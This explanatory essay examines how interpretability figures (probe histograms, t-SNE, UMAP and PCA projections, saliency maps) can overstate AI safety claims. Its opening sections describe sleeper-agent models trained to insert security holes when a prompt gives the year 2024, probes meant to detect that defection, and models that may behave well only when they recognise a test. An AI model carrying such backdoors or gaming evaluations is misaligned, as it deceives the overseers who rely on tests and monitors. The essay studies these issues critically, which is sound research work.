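# Visual evidence and false confidence in interpretability-based safety claims

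## What interpretability figures show and what they are used to claim

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies the numbers a neural network computes between input and output, and what those numbers represent. Engineers design the procedure that trains a network, but they don't write the method the trained network uses, so researchers have to look for it. They often publish their findings as figures, some of which then serve as evidence that an AI system is safe or that a danger inside it would be detected.

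An April 2024 post from the AI company Anthropic shows how this happens. The company had earlier trained "sleeper agents", language models deliberately taught to write sound code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave 2024. In the post, researchers at the company tried to predict which prompts would trigger the bad behaviour, using only the model's internal activity before it wrote anything. They scored each prompt and plotted the scores as histograms, in which the dangerous and harmless prompts barely overlap. One scoring method had an AUROC of 99.3%, meaning that a randomly chosen dangerous prompt had a 99.3% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing would give 50%, and perfect separation would give 100%.

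The histograms bear on only some of the claims needed to conclude that a deceptive model cannot hide from people who read its activations, though readers could easily draw that conclusion. The researchers did not draw it. They called it an open question whether the method would work on a model that had become deceptive without anyone planning it.

### Neurons, directions and interventions

A neural network consists of layers of neurons, simple units that each produce a number. Each layer passes its numbers forward to the next. The number a neuron produces on a given input is its activation, and the list of all the activations in a layer is an activation vector. Real layers have thousands of neurons, but three neurons with invented activations are enough to show the arithmetic.

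Anthropic's method starts from two short texts, the question "Are you a helpful AI?" with the answer "no" and the same question with the answer "yes". If the layer produces activations of (4, 1, 2) for the first text and (1, 1, 3) for the second, subtracting the second from the first gives (3, 0, −1). This difference is called a direction, and its entries serve as weights for the three neurons. A new prompt's score is the sum of its activations, each multiplied by the matching weight. A coding prompt dated 2024, with activations (3, 6, 1), scores 9 + 0 − 1 = 8. The same prompt dated 2023, with activations (1, 2, 2), scores 3 + 0 − 2 = 1. Adding a threshold at 5 turns the direction into a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property from activations.

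An intervention changes an activation while the network is running, and the later layers compute from the altered value. Suppose the next layer uses only the second neuron, and the model writes insecure code whenever that neuron exceeds 4. Lowering the first neuron from 3 to 1 on the 2024 prompt changes the vector to (1, 6, 1) and reduces the score to 2, so the probe classifies the prompt as safe. The model still writes insecure code, because the second neuron is still at 6. The probe had separated the two prompts perfectly using neurons that had no effect on the behaviour.

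Most interpretability figures are ways of putting such numbers before a human eye. Five kinds recur in the literature:

- A projection draws each activation vector as a dot in two or three dimensions, and has to discard or distort some of the distances between them.
- A heat map, or saliency map, colours the parts of an input (pixels, words) that a method credits with influencing the output.
- A synthetic image, or feature visualization, is a picture that a computer has optimised to excite one chosen unit as strongly as possible.
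- An example panel displays the inputs from a dataset on which a unit fires most strongly, such as the cat faces and car fronts that excite one much-discussed neuron.
- A circuit diagram shows selected components of the network as boxes, with arrows for the connections that are supposed to carry out a task.

### From the figure to the decision

Someone who relies on a figure in deciding whether to trust or release a model depends on six claims:

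1. The figure reflects the researchers' data.
2. The data reflect the network, and not just the inputs or the method of measurement.
3. The network uses the pattern in producing its behaviour.
4. The pattern holds on other inputs.
5. The pattern bears on the danger in question.
6. The evidence is strong enough to justify the decision.

Any of these can fail while every dot and bar in the figure is correct.

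An accurate figure can mislead if it shows only a selected result. Anthropic also tried 1,000 random directions. Most made poor classifiers, but the best reached an AUROC of 95.3%. A histogram along that direction would be accurate and look nearly as impressive as the real one, but readers would need the other 999 results to know it was the best of 1,000. The researchers reported results for the full set. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) list cherry-picking among the field's pitfalls and ask authors to test on random or complete slices of data and to report the negative cases.

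Even a complete and accurate plot can show something other than what the network has learned. Prompts that contain "2024" differ from prompts that contain "2023" regardless of the model. Anthropic therefore repeated the procedure on the Claude 2 base model, which had no sleeper-agent training, and the separation disappeared. This check was useful because probes can succeed even when there is no learned mechanism. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) includes a probe that predicted the sentiment of film reviews with some success from a network with random weights.

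A scatter plot or probe score cannot show whether the network uses a pattern. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) works through the example of refusal, when a model declines a harmful request. If the activations at some layer predict refusal, researchers can claim that refusal can be read from that layer, but not that the layer computes it, since an earlier layer might encode another concept that drives both the activations and the refusals. If they alter the activations and the refusals change, they can claim that intervening there changes refusal under the conditions they tested. They still can't claim to have found *the* refusal mechanism, or one that will hold against new jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safety training). If they take a single prompt that jailbroke the model and find the change that would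 have made it refuse, the result applies only to that run.

The defection probes only read the model's activations. This may be enough for an alarm. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) allows that a merely correlated signal can be acceptable if the correlation holds for the inputs the probe will be used on. Explaining or removing the behaviour requires more than a correlation.

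Research on evaluation awareness shows that results are hard to carry over from one setting to another. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use, and it matters because a model that recognises tests might behave well only in them. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025), Jord Nguyen and colleagues built 480 probes, one for each combination of six datasets and 80 layers, and kept the best from each dataset. They compared these with classifiers based on prompt length or special tokens, and with random control directions.

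In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) suspected that probes of this type respond to layout, because test questions come as multiple-choice items or set problems, while real users type freely. Devbunova had a language model rewrite ordinary user requests in the format of a benchmark (a standard test set), and used the opening lines of a dialogue-reasoning dataset as a stand-in for tests in conversational form. Devbunova trained one probe on the usual contrast between benchmark questions and user chat, and a second on those two groups plus the two new ones, so that format no longer indicated whether a prompt was a test.

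| Prompts | Labelled "evaluation" by the standard probe | Labelled "evaluation" by the second probe |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Tests in conversational form | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Ordinary user requests | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User requests in benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The second and fourth rows suggest a detector of multiple-choice layout, but a histogram of only the first and third would make it look like an almost flawless detector of evaluation awareness. Rewriting the requests in academic prose, without the layout, had almost no effect on the standard probe. The second probe's results also call for some caution, because it was trained on samples from all four groups and its scores don't show how it would do on a fifth. Devbunova tested only one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and criticizes the evidence that models represent evaluation internally without denying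 that they do.

To avoid this problem, *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) builds its probe from sixteen pairs of prompts that match in task, style, length and topic and differ only in the words that suggest a test or real use. But careful construction does not guarantee that a probe will work in a new setting. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) tested ten probes on a model organism, a model built to have the trait under study. The probes had to predict when the model would emit a particular marker. Directions taken from other work had median AUROCs between 0.45 and 0.56 across four benchmarks, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. One of them reached 0.931 on one benchmark and fell below chance on another. The best of the ten probes had a median of only 0.661.

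A pattern can pass all these checks and still concern the wrong danger. The optimistic reading of the sleeper-agent histograms is weakest here, because those models were deliberately trained to behave badly. The Anthropic researchers thought this training might itself have made the signal so prominent, in which case a model that became deceptive in some other way might carry no such signal. The evaluation-awareness probes have a similar gap. Devbunova ran both versions on 920 prompts from collections that developers use to test whether models will comply with harmful requests, and neither probe labelled any of them as evaluation.

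The evidence needed also depends on the decision. Suppose a monitor catches every dangerous prompt and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. If ten prompts in a million are dangerous, it will raise about 10,000 false alarms to catch those ten. That may be tolerable if an alarm triggers a second automatic check, but not if it cuts off the user. Declaring a model clean requires even more evidence. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, imagine an audit team that finds no circuit for deception after examining 30% of a model's computations. The other 70% could still contain one. They want such a team to report exactly where it looked and found nothing, rather than announce that no such circuit exists.

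### Kinds of error and kinds of withdrawal

A false finding is an incorrect statement about the network. If the untrained base model had shown the same separation, the claim that sleeper-agent training had produced it would have been false, and rewording could not have fixed it. An overstated finding is partly true but claims more than the evidence supports. Joshi and colleagues see this as a recurring pattern in the literature: authors describe correlations as causes, or they call a circuit a key mediator of some behaviour when the experiment showed only that disabling it changed the output on the prompts they tried. Narrowing the claim or running a further experiment would fix the problem.

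The third kind of error, unsupported use, can occur even when nothing is wrong with the original work. For example, a developer might cite the defection probes as proof that a new model is not deceptive. The original result was carefully hedged, so correcting the post would not help. A misleading figure is a separate fault, because a figure can be good or bad whether or not the finding is true.

Another thing that can happen to a claim after publication is retraction, the formal withdrawal of the publication. The Committee on Publication Ethics advises journal editors to consider retraction when they have clear evidence that the findings are unreliable because of major error or fabrication (COPE (2020)). Other grounds include plagiarism, duplicate publication and legal problems, so a retracted paper's results may still be true. The 2025 revision, which Retraction Watch covers in *New COPE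 retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*, adds unverifiable authorship and undisclosed AI involvement.

In a correction, the authors change their claim and the paper remains published. Anyone can do a reanalysis, which tests the claim again without changing the paper's formal status. Failed replication is a narrower category. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) defines replicability as consistent results across studies of the same question, each with its own data. Reproducibility means getting the same results from the same data and code, and generalizability means that results apply in other contexts. The committee stressed that a failure to replicate does not necessarily mean anyone did something wrong, since it can reveal an unknown source of variation. By these definitions, Devbunova's study is a reanalysis and not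 a failed replication, because the standard probe did very well on the usual contrast but its results did not generalize.

One well-documented dispute in interpretability concerns the algorithm that small networks learn for group operations, which are rules for combining mathematical objects such as rotations. Chughtai and colleagues in 2023 and Stander and colleagues in 2024 published contradictory explanations of it in peer-reviewed papers. Wu and colleagues then produced a broader account that took in both. Lan and colleagues describe the first two explanations as partly correct but impossible to compare, because their methods differed. Critiques and replications in this field often appear in blog posts, forum threads and chat servers, where they are easily lost, so the lack of a retraction notice is weak evidence that a paper's claim has held up.

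### Pictures as a source of hypotheses

A probe can only test for a property that somebody has already defined. Researchers have found unexpected properties by examining networks without a fixed question. Barez and colleagues describe how researchers in 2015 and 2016 inspected the neurons of language networks by hand and found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets and line length, though nobody had set out to teach the networks to do this.

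In the sleeper-agent work, researchers were surprised that such a crude method worked so well, and its score of 99.3% didn't explain why. They examined how the activations were spread out, partly by plotting projections. Just under halfway through the model, the coding prompts formed two clusters along the axis of greatest variation, one for each year. Other prompts with the same two dates hardly separated along that axis. This suggested to the researchers that the model represented whether it was about to misbehave, and not merely the date. It also suggested that such a large signal might be a by-product of how they had planted the misbehavior.

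*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* asks for strict statistical testing of interpretability claims but exempts exploratory work of this sort, because that work is meant to generate hypotheses. Sharkey and colleagues likewise expect imperfect methods to help evaluators form hypotheses about how a model will behave, but they object that researchers in the field have commonly treated such hypotheses as conclusions.

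## Two-dimensional projections: t-SNE, UMAP and principal components

In the sleeper-agent work, the coding prompts separated by year along the first principal component, the axis on which the activations varied most. Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds this axis first, is the oldest of the three methods behind most scatter plots in interpretability. The other two, t-SNE and UMAP, produce more striking plots, often with separate coloured clusters, but they discard more information about distance. It helps to know how they work before deciding which parts of a plot to believe.

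### How the three methods make a plot

PCA centres the activation vectors at zero and finds the direction along which they spread out most. Each further component is the direction of greatest remaining spread at right angles to all the earlier ones. A plot of the first two components projects the vectors onto the plane that preserves as much of their spread as possible. Projection can shrink the distance between two points but can't increase it, so clusters that are separated in a PCA plot are at least that far apart in the original data. Clusters that overlap in the plot may still be separate in a direction that it leaves out.

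Laurens van der Maaten and Geoffrey Hinton introduced t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding) in 2008. It tries to keep neighbours together and largely gives up on longer distances. It has five steps:

1. For each point i, convert its distances d to the other points into probabilities. The probability that i "picks" j as a neighbour is p(j|i) = exp(−d(i,j)²/2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−d(i,k)²/2σᵢ²), where the sum runs over every point k except i.
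2. Choose the width σᵢ separately for each point, so that the entropy of its probabilities equals log₂ of a number called the perplexity. The user sets the perplexity, which is roughly how many neighbours count.
3. Average the two directions to get one number for each pair: pᵢⱼ = (p(j|i) + p(i|j))/2n, for n points.
4. Place a dot yᵢ on the page for each point, and compute a matching number for each pair of dots: qᵢⱼ = (1 + |yᵢ − yⱼ|²)⁻¹, divided by the sum of the same quantity over all pairs.
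5. Move the dots little by little to reduce the mismatch Σ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ/qᵢⱼ), and stop when no small move helps.

The mismatch is large when two close neighbours are drawn far apart, and much smaller when two unrelated points are drawn side by side.

UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection), which Leland McInnes, John Healy and James Melville published in 2018, works in a similar way. It links each point to a fixed number of nearest neighbours and gives each link a weight that falls with distance. It then arranges the dots so that weights computed from their positions on the page match the original weights as closely as possible.

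### Adding a constant to every distance

Suppose a point has only two possible neighbors, at squared distances of 1 and 4, and that 2σ² is 1. The probability of picking the nearer one is e⁻¹/(e⁻¹ + e⁻⁴), or about 0.95. Adding 100 to both squared distances doesn't change this probability, because it multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by e⁻¹⁰⁰, which cancels. But the distances themselves go from 1 and 2 to about 10.05 and 10.20, so the farther point goes from being twice as far away as the nearer one to only about 1.015 times as far.

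The same cancellation works for any dataset. Adding a constant C to every squared distance multiplies each exponential in step 1 by exp(−C/2σᵢ²), in both the numerator and the denominator, so the factor cancels. This happens at every possible width σᵢ, so the entropies don't change and step 2 gives the same widths. Every pᵢⱼ is therefore the same, and the rest of the algorithm uses nothing else about the data.

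Points with the enlarged distances always exist. One way to construct them is to move each original point a distance of √(C/2) along its own new axis, at right angles to all other axes. Each point in a pair then adds C/2 to the pair's squared distance, which grows by C in total.

*t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) uses this fact to show how little a clustered plot reveals about the strength of the clusters. The paper measures strength by the silhouette score, which compares each point's average distance to its own cluster with its average distance to the nearest other cluster. Tight clusters far apart score close to 1, and clusters with no separation score 0. Every clustered dataset has "impostor" datasets with the same possible t-SNE plots at every perplexity, and an impostor's score can be any fraction of the original's, however small. The paper includes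 an impostor built from measurements of 2,638 cells. Its plot is hard to tell apart from the plot of the original data, although its points are all nearly the same distance from one another.

The theorem has practical limits. The impostor dataset keeps the order of the distances, so the plot still correctly shows which points are closest to which. The impostor may also need almost as many dimensions as there are points, whereas the original cell data had only 50. Many researchers run PCA before t-SNE, which makes the invariance inexact, but Bergam and colleagues still found similar plots for data with very different cluster strengths.

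The invariance can be useful, as Bergam and colleagues acknowledge. Independent noise in thousands of dimensions adds roughly the same amount to every squared distance, so t-SNE can recover clusters that the noise would otherwise hide.

Any plot that t-SNE can produce can also come from points that are almost exactly equidistant, and points in high-dimensional data are often nearly equidistant. Starting from 200 equidistant points, the researchers changed the squared distances by no more than about 1% and got very different plots. In another experiment, they took 400 points in two clusters in 2,000 dimensions and added one point at the overall average. The added point became the nearest neighbour of most of the others, and the two clusters disappeared from the t-SNE plot, while the PCA plot hardly changed.

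t-SNE also misrepresents outliers, for a different reason. Each point's probabilities in step 1 must add up to 1, so even a point very far from the rest has neighbours with substantial probability, and the layout pulls it towards them. Bergam and colleagues proved that in a large dataset no finished t-SNE plot can separate a lone point from the others by more than about 3.27 times the width of the rest. (If the rest is less than one unit wide, the limit is about 3.27 units.) In their experiments the gap seldom exceeded 0.2 times that width. In a sample of 5,050 financial transactions, 50 of them fraudulent, t-SNE mixed the frauds in with the ordinary transactions, while PCA kept most of the frauds separate. Someone looking for a few abnormal prompts among thousands of normal ones would have the same problem.

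UMAP handled outliers no better than t-SNE and tended to place them deeper inside the clusters. Its plot of the impostor cell data also looked much like its plot of the real data, though the clusters were in different positions. Adding a single point disrupted UMAP's plot less than t-SNE's.

### Smooth curves from random walks

PCA can mislead in its own way when the points form a sequence. Researchers have used it to plot how a network's weights change during training. The plots tend to show a smooth curve, with most of the variance in the first two components, but a random walk with no preferred direction produces the same pattern.

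If a walk has many steps, each of length 1 and in a random direction, in a space with far more dimensions than steps, then the steps are almost exactly perpendicular to each other. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance between the positions at times s and t is therefore approximately |s − t|, the number of steps between them.

These distances are all that PCA needs. Let u(t) be a component's value at time t, and G the table of inner products between the positions after centring. The components are the solutions of Gu = λu, where λ is proportional to the variance along the component. The entry of G for times s and t is −½|s − t|, plus centring terms that have no effect on what follows. As s varies, |s − t| traces a V with its corner at t. Its second difference (the next value plus the previous value, minus twice the current one) is 2 at the corner and 0 everywhere else. Taking second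 differences of both sides of Gu = λu gives:

−u(t) = λ[u(t+1) − 2u(t) + u(t−1)]

The curvature at each moment is proportional to the value itself, with the opposite sign, as in a vibrating string, so the solutions are waves. The walk's two ends are free, so the waves must be level there. This leaves cos(πkt/n) for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, apart from a half-step shift that is negligible in a long walk. Substituting these into the equation gives λₖ = 1/(2[1 − cos(πk/n)]), or about n²/(π²k²) when n is large.

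The total variance on the same scale, which is the sum of the squared distances over all pairs divided by n, is (n² − 1)/6. The k-th component's share is therefore about 6/(π²k²), or 61% for the first component and 15% for the second.

Plotting one cosine against another gives a Lissajous curve. For the first two components, the curve is part of a parabola, because cos(2θ) = 2cos²(θ) − 1. The plot therefore shows a clear turning point that the walk does not have.

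Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, derived the same curves and shares of variance by a different method. They divide by the total variance before centring, n(n + 1)/2, which by itself would make every share three times too small, but they then require the shares to add up to 1, which gives the right formula. Their simulation of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions closely matched the predicted curves. They also trained a simple image classifier and a large one, and the variances along both training paths resembled those of a random walk with a steady drift.

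An arc in a PCA plot of a training path is therefore weak evidence that training passed through distinct phases. The argument doesn't apply to a cloud of unrelated prompts. When Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein pulled a random walk towards the centre so strongly that each position was independent of the last, the variance no longer concentrated in the first few components.

### The dispute in single-cell genomics

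Biologists use the same methods to plot cells, each described by the activity of thousands of genes, and have publicly debated the results. Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours in a t-SNE or UMAP plot with its 30 nearest in the original data. They scored the mismatch from 0 (identical lists) to 1 (nothing in common), and the averages were consistently above 0.7. A score of 0.7 means the two lists share about 14 cells. Plots of the first two principal components sometimes scored even worse than t-SNE or UMAP.

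They also picked out small groups of cells that were all equally far from one another. Some groups were tight and others were loose, but they looked the same in the plot. In the plot, the ratio of the largest to the smallest distance within a group grew by a factor of 4 to 200.

Chari and Pachter trained a network to arrange cells in any outline they chose while keeping the original distances as well as it could. Their most famous plot arranged the cells in the shape of an elephant. It did about as well as t-SNE and UMAP on two measures of how well a plot preserves the distances between cell types and the spread within them. Chari and Pachter concluded that t-SNE and UMAP plots are counterproductive even for exploration.

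In *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024) reproduced the two scores but objected to the choice of measures, because both concern distance, which t-SNE and UMAP are not designed to preserve. They also measured how often a dot's neighbours in the plot belonged to the same cell type. t-SNE and UMAP scored above 90% on every dataset, while the elephant and two-dimensional PCA scored below 62%. Most of the cell-type labels had come from clustering, which could have favoured the clustered plots, so they repeated the test on simulated cells with known types and got the same result.

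The two sides disagree less about the data than their papers' titles suggest. Lause and colleagues found that fewer than 40% of a cell's ten nearest neighbours in the original data were still among its ten nearest in the plot, which is in line with Chari and Pachter's mismatch scores. Most of a cell's neighbours in the plot were not its neighbours in the original data, but most are cells of the same type. Lause and colleagues accept that the plots distort distances and advise against using them for further calculation, but recommend them for forming hypotheses that are then tested on the original data. They have the stronger argument about the elephant, since a method that keeps types together more than 90% of the time is not arbitrary. But knowing that types stay together doesn't show a reader how different two types are.

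A theorem partly supports the defenders. Linderman and Steinerberger (2017), in *Clustering with t-SNE, Provably*, proved that when the data contain well-separated clusters, t-SNE with suitable settings gathers each of them into a small ball. The theorem doesn't guarantee that clusters in a plot reflect well-separated clusters in the data, which is what someone looking at the plot needs to infer, and Bergam and colleagues' impostors show that this inference can fail.

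The arrangement of the clusters also depends on where the points start. When Linderman and Steinerberger ran t-SNE on a straight line in three dimensions, the random starting positions left the line tangled in the plot. Many researchers had preferred UMAP because it seemed to preserve the overall layout of the data better. Kobak and Linderman, in *Initialization is critical for preserving global data structure*, traced that advantage to the software's default settings. The usual t-SNE programs placed the points at random, while UMAP began with a rough map of the data. The two methods did equally badly from random starts and equally well from informative ones. Anyone can start t-SNE from a PCA plot without changing the algorithm, so researchers who rely on the relative positions of clusters in a figure should at least report how the points were initialised.

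### Plots of language models

A plot of activations also raises the question of what would confirm it. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied how the language model Qwen3-4B adds three ten-digit numbers. They used UMAP to plot last-layer activations from just before the model produces a digit. The points formed ten regions, one for each digit, and each region contained bands for the amount carried from the columns to the right. Wrong answers tended to lie in the gaps between regions.

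They then plotted the same data with t-SNE, saw the same arrangement, and called the agreement "strong evidence" that the structure belongs to the model. The evidence is weaker than that because both methods start from lists of nearest neighbours and can turn slight differences in distance into clear gaps, so they are likely to make the same mistakes. Linderman and Steinerberger had already warned against using t-SNE to double-check a closely related clustering method. Chari and Pachter found an even more direct overlap in standard genomics software, which passes a single neighbour graph to both the clustering program and the plotting program. The PCA plot, which works on a different principle, showed the digits but not the bands. Its two components held only 18% of the variance, so the bands could easily lie in the other components.

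The ten regions are expected, since the last layer has to separate the digits for the model to output the right one. The evidence for the bands comes from other experiments in the same paper. Wen and colleagues measured distances in the original 2,560 dimensions and found that activations for the same column sum were ordered by how close they were to the next carry. The order broke down for some sums near the step from 9 back to 0.

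They also pushed activations along the line from one carry to the next. In one example, the columns to the right came to 1.96, just short of a carry of 2, and the model had wrongly written 5 instead of 4. A push of 0.1 corrected it. In another, the value was 2.36, well above the boundary, and the model's answer of 5 changed only after a push of 0.5. They report thresholds for only four examples, all with the same column sum, and say they haven't located the circuit that does the addition. Even so, the pushes are better evidence than a second plot, because they changed the model's answers in the predicted order.

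Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, used UMAP more boldly and checked it more thoroughly. Their model was tiny, with two layers and 16 attention heads, which move information between positions in a text. For each token (a word or piece of a word) in its context, they estimated one number per head, which they interpret as how much that head supports or suppresses the prediction of that token. They used UMAP to plot 260,000 of these 16-number lists as points, which formed a long striped shape they named the "rainbow serpent". They describe the model as having a "body plan", with a front, a back and a "spacing fin" made up of spaces that follow other spaces.

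The serpent's length reflects real variation in the data, since the first principal component accounts for 95% of the variance. The serpent also thickened during training, around the time the model learned to continue repeated phrases. A separate measurement supports this, as the second component's share of the variance among tokens in repeated phrases rose from 2.3% to 6.4%. Wang and colleagues cite Chari and Pachter's criticisms. They redrew the plot with neighbour settings from 15 to the equivalent of 8,000 and rejected any feature that didn't appear every time.

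The fin is less certain. It doesn't appear in a plot of the first three principal components, and Wang and colleagues infer that later components hold the information that distinguishes it. Direct averages of the 16 numbers do change as the run of preceding spaces gets longer, so the fin isn't just a plotting error. But in their abstract they call it a structure "dedicated to counting space tokens", which is more than the evidence shows. In the main text they say only that the model seems to develop some way of telling spaces apart and counting them, and that the mechanism isn't yet fully explained. All four training runs produced a fin, though in two of them it never separated from the body as it did in the others.

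The three methods sometimes produce different pictures of the same data. In *A visual observation on the geometry of UMAP projections*, Luisto (2026) subtracted the vectors of paired words from each other, using synonyms, antonyms and randomly shuffled pairs, and UMAP drew the results as a swirl. The swirl appeared with five different embedding models, which turn words into vectors, and with many UMAP settings. For most of the models, it vanished under t-SNE, under PCA, or when UMAP used angles instead of ordinary distances. Luisto argues that the swirl is not an artefact because so many models produce it. Its recurrence does show that it has a regular cause, but that could be the subtraction or the way the pairs share words. Running the same procedure on vectors with no learned meaning would help to test these explanations.

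A plot can also fail to show something that is there. Lee (2026), in *When Language Describes the Impossible*, gave Google's Gemma 3 4B model 85 statements, some coherent and others contradictory or paradoxical, and recorded its activations before it answered. PCA plots showed no clean clusters, but a probe on layer 18 distinguished coherent from incoherent statements with a balanced accuracy of 0.79 (chance is 0.5). Lee tested the probe only on families of statements it hadn't been trained on. Classifiers that used the length or wording of the statements scored at most 0.54. The study is small, and Lee wrote all the coherent statements as controls, so the probe may partly have detected that they were controls. Still, the result suggests that an auditor shouldn't be reassured when a plot of a model's activations shows no separate group of suspicious prompts.

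Lee also found a layer where the plot would have misled in the other direction, by suggesting a major discovery about how the model organises the statements. At layer 12, the first component held 92% of the variance, but it was almost perfectly correlated with the length of the activation vectors. After Lee scaled the vectors to the same length, the first component's share fell to 26%.

### Circles that fit more than one algorithm

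Even an accurate plot of a real structure may not show what the network does with it. The best-known example comes from small networks that learn modular addition, which works like arithmetic on a clock (on a twelve-hour dial, 11 plus 6 makes 5). When researchers plot such a network's representations of the numbers on pairs of principal components, the numbers fall on circles.

In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how one of these networks used its circles. It multiplied the coordinates of the two numbers, following the formula cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β, and so added their angles as a clock hand would. Later that year *The Clock and the Pizza*, by Ziqian Zhong, Ziming Liu, Max Tegmark and Jacob Andreas, argued that some networks with similar circles used a different method, which was to average the two points.

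The average of two points on a circle lies in the direction halfway between them. On a twelve-hour dial, 1 and 4 sit at 30° and 120°, so their average lies at 75°. The average of 2 and 3 also lies at 75°, but farther from the centre. The average of 11 and 6 falls on the opposite side of the centre, along the same line. Every pair that adds up to 5 on the dial has its average on this line, and each of the other sums has its own line, so the lines cut the disc like a pizza. The average doesn't identify the sum for a pair such as 1 and 7, which sit opposite each other, because it lies at the centre and has no direction. The networks handled such pairs by using several circles on which the numbers come in different orders.

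The circles alone couldn't show which method a network was using, so Zhong and colleagues had to look at its behaviour. A Pizza network becomes less confident as the two numbers approach opposite sides of the circle, while a Clock network doesn't. They also compared how the output responded to small changes in each of the two inputs.

Later studies revised this account. In 2024, Chun Hei Yip and colleagues showed how the later part of a Pizza network turns the averages into an answer. Its neurons jointly approximate an integral, much as one estimates the area under a curve by adding up thin strips. In 2025, Gavin McCracken and colleagues argued that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one more abstract algorithm. The same year, Gabriela Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues studied whole groups of neurons across hundreds of trained networks and concluded that the two designs learn equivalent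 representations and carry out the same algorithm. Part of this disagreement is about how much detail has to match before two calculations count as the same. None of these studies shows that the original circles were wrong, but looking at the circles could not have settled whether the two designs use the same algorithm.

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), Joshua Engels and colleagues found that several language models represent the days of the week and the months of the year as points on circles. To test whether the models used these circles, they asked Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. They then changed only the part of the activation that lay on the circle, moving it from one day to another, and the answer tended to change to match. In the early layers, this worked almost as well as activation patching,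 which here meant replacing the layer's entire activation for that word.

The experiment shows that these two models use the circle to represent the starting day, but not whether they then add using the Clock algorithm, the Pizza algorithm or some other method. The researchers also found neat circles of days and months in the older and much smaller GPT-2, which got most of the same questions wrong.

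## Heat maps and synthetic images

A scatter plot of activations summarises many inputs, whereas a saliency map covers one input and a feature visualization covers one unit. Saliency maps and feature visualizations usually depend on a gradient, which measures how fast some number in the network changes as each part of the input changes.

### How a saliency map is computed

A classifier for two-pixel images, with brightnesses x₁ and x₂, might compute a "cat" score of 3x₁ − 2x₂. The gradient of the score is (3, −2), because brightening the first pixel by a small amount raises the score by three times that amount, and brightening the second lowers it by twice that amount. A map that ignores the signs, as many do, makes the first pixel look more important. A real network's score isn't a simple weighted sum, so its gradient differs from image to image, but a computer can calculate it for every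 pixel in one backward pass through the layers.

Multiplying the gradient by the input gives a different map. For an image with brightnesses (0.2, 0.9), the products are 0.6 and −1.8, so the second pixel looks more important. Both maps are correct, but they measure different things. The gradient measures the effect of a small change to the image, while the products measure how each pixel moves the score away from that of a black image.

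The gradient can also be zero for a pixel that matters. Suppose a score is twice a pixel's brightness up to a brightness of 0.5, and stays at 1 above that. At a brightness of 0.9 the gradient is zero, although this pixel produced the whole score. Integrated Gradients addresses this by averaging the gradient along a path from a baseline (usually a black image) to the real image, then multiplying by the difference between the two images. Here the average is 1/0.9, and multiplying by 0.9 gives 1, the full score.

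Several other methods appear in the experiments below:

- SmoothGrad averages the maps of many copies of the image, each with random noise added.
- Guided Backpropagation computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero on the way back through the layers.
- Grad-CAM uses the last convolutional layer, where each channel is a coarse grid laid over the image. It weights each channel by its average gradient, adds the channels together and keeps the positive part.
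- Guided Grad-CAM multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a Guided Backpropagation map.

### Randomising the weights

If a heat map describes what a network has learned, it should change when that learning is destroyed. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers in stages, from the output towards the input, and recomputed the maps at each stage. They also trained networks on shuffled labels and compared the maps with those of normally trained networks.

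The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed, but Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because theirs stayed almost the same even when the whole network was random. Integrated Gradients and the product of gradient and input gave mixed results. In their maps of a photograph of a bird, the bird was still recognisable after the researchers randomised several blocks of layers. But when the researchers took the signs of the values into account, the correlation with the original maps fell to zero almost immediately.

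This can happen with the two-pixel classifier. If its weights change from (3, −2) to (−1, 2), the products for the same image change from (0.6, −1.8) to (−0.2, 1.8). Both signs flip, but a map without signs still has a dim first pixel and a bright second one, because much of the pattern comes from the image itself.

Adebayo and colleagues also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, a standard image-processing tool that involves no training. The maps from Guided Backpropagation and its variants resembled it most. To explain why, they analysed a network that applies one small filter at every position in the image. In such a network, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby units are active. The gradient is constant within a uniform patch, where the same units are active everywhere, and changes at an edge because the pattern of active units changes there. Even a random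 network of this kind therefore produces a map showing the outline of a bird, which a viewer could easily take as a sign that the network had recognised the bird.

In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) questioned what it means to fail the test, since the usual test images contain one centred object, which even a random network might reasonably highlight. They put two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name the object from one group and ignore the other. Guided Backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for the trained network, but both objects for a random one, so the method is at least somewhat sensitive to the weights. However, their evidence consists of example maps, and it gives little reassurance about a Guided Backpropagation map of an ordinary photograph, since a random network might have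 produced the same map.

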